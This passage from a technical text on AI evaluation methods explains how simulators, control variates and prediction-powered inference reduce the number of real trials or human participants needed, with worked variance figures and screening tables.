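where the Fᵢ are scores from n real sessions, the Gᵢ are simulated scores on the same tasks, the G′ⱼ are simulated scores on k further tasks, and β is the 0.5 in the example. For any β fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator isn't. With the best β, the share of the original variance that remains is

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores on the same task. If k is much larger than n, a correlation of 0.7 leaves about 51% of the variance, so 51 real sessions do the work of 100. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91%, and one near zero saves nothing.

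Luo and colleagues found one case where simulation greatly reduced the number of real trials needed and one where it barely helped. For a self-driving system at intersections, the simulator's predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with results from real drives. Combining 138 real drives with 781 simulated ones reduced the variance of one measure by 83%, which would have taken about 807 real drives without a simulator. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by less than 1%.

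They then used 50 of the robot's 200 real trials to train a small model to predict real scores from simulated ones and the speed command. The correlation rose to 0.62, and by their formula 145 trials would now be as informative as 200. But the 50 training trials bring the total to 195, only five fewer than 200.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to any prediction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), and a later version with an adjustable weight on the predictions to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024). The original version uses β = 1, which can make an estimate worse. If real and simulated scores vary equally and there are many extra simulations, the variance is 2(1 − ρ) times what it would be without predictions, so the method helps only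 when ρ is above 0.5. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight keeps the variance from ever being higher than it would be without predictions.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the β = 1 version on a robot arm that picks up objects. They scanned about 120 real objects into a simulator and combined 60 real trials with hundreds of simulated ones.

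| What they tested | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General robot model, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same model without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

At a correlation of 0.72, the variance formula suggests a saving of almost half. The measured saving was smaller, partly because Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals that are guaranteed to be valid with small samples. When they used one simulator in place of reality, so that they knew the right answer, the usual control-variate intervals sometimes missed it more often than they should. With few real sessions, the estimated variance can be too low, which makes the intervals too narrow.

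In the last row, the simulator's predictions separated the hard starting position from the easy ones but did not capture differences among the easy ones. Comparisons between partners can have the same problem. A stand-in may predict that every partner earns less in a cramped kitchen, but that difficulty largely cancels when two partners play in the same kitchens. The correlation that matters is then between one partner's simulated lead over the other and its real lead.

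Both studies tested machines that worked without a human partner. With people, the savings will often be smaller, because much of the variation is between individuals. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 40 between people and 20 between kitchens. A stand-in that perfectly predicted the average score in every kitchen would have a correlation of only √(20²/(20² + 40²)) ≈ 0.45 with single sessions, leaving 80% of the variance unexplained. A stand-in that ranks partners well can therefore still do little to reduce the number of participants needed. To do better, it would have to predict how a particular person plays, for example from a practice game.

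### Testing in stages

The easiest way to use fewer people is to show them fewer candidates. A score that is quick to compute, such as the partners' rewards with a stand-in, screens out weak candidates, and people judge the finalists. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes this approach in research on explanations of AI decisions. Chen and colleagues simulated how useful different explanations would be to choose which ones to test in user studies. The simulation could detect large differences between explanations, but it couldn't replace the user studies, partly because it left out people's cognitive biases.

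Screening can discard the best human model. Suppose nine of ten models are equally good, the tenth is better by one standard deviation of the screening score's error, and the errors are independent.

| Finalists | Chance that the best model is among them | Pairs to compare | People, at 135 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 65% | 3 | 405 |
| 5 | 82% | 10 | 1,350 |
| 10 | 100% | 45 | 6,075 |

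Keeping only the winner of the screening stage would discard the best model two times out of three. Keeping five finalists would reduce this risk to about one in six and still require less than a quarter of the people needed for a full comparison.

Real screening errors may be worse, because they aren't random. In the door game, screening by likelihood would keep the one model that leads to the wrong door, and a cloned stand-in may favour cloned human models. It is safer to reject only clear failures, such as a human model whose partner never serves a soup, and to keep the candidates that do best on several different easy-to-compute scores. Also sending one or two randomly chosen rejects to the human test would give some idea of how often the screening goes wrong.

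Evaluators can also drop finalists while people are still testing them, but they need statistics that account for repeated checks. If two finalists are equally good, someone who checks an ordinary 5% test five times at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, will still find a difference about 14% of the time. Using earlier votes to choose which pair to show next causes a similar problem. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier votes don't affect this choice, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* develops a ranking method that allows them to.
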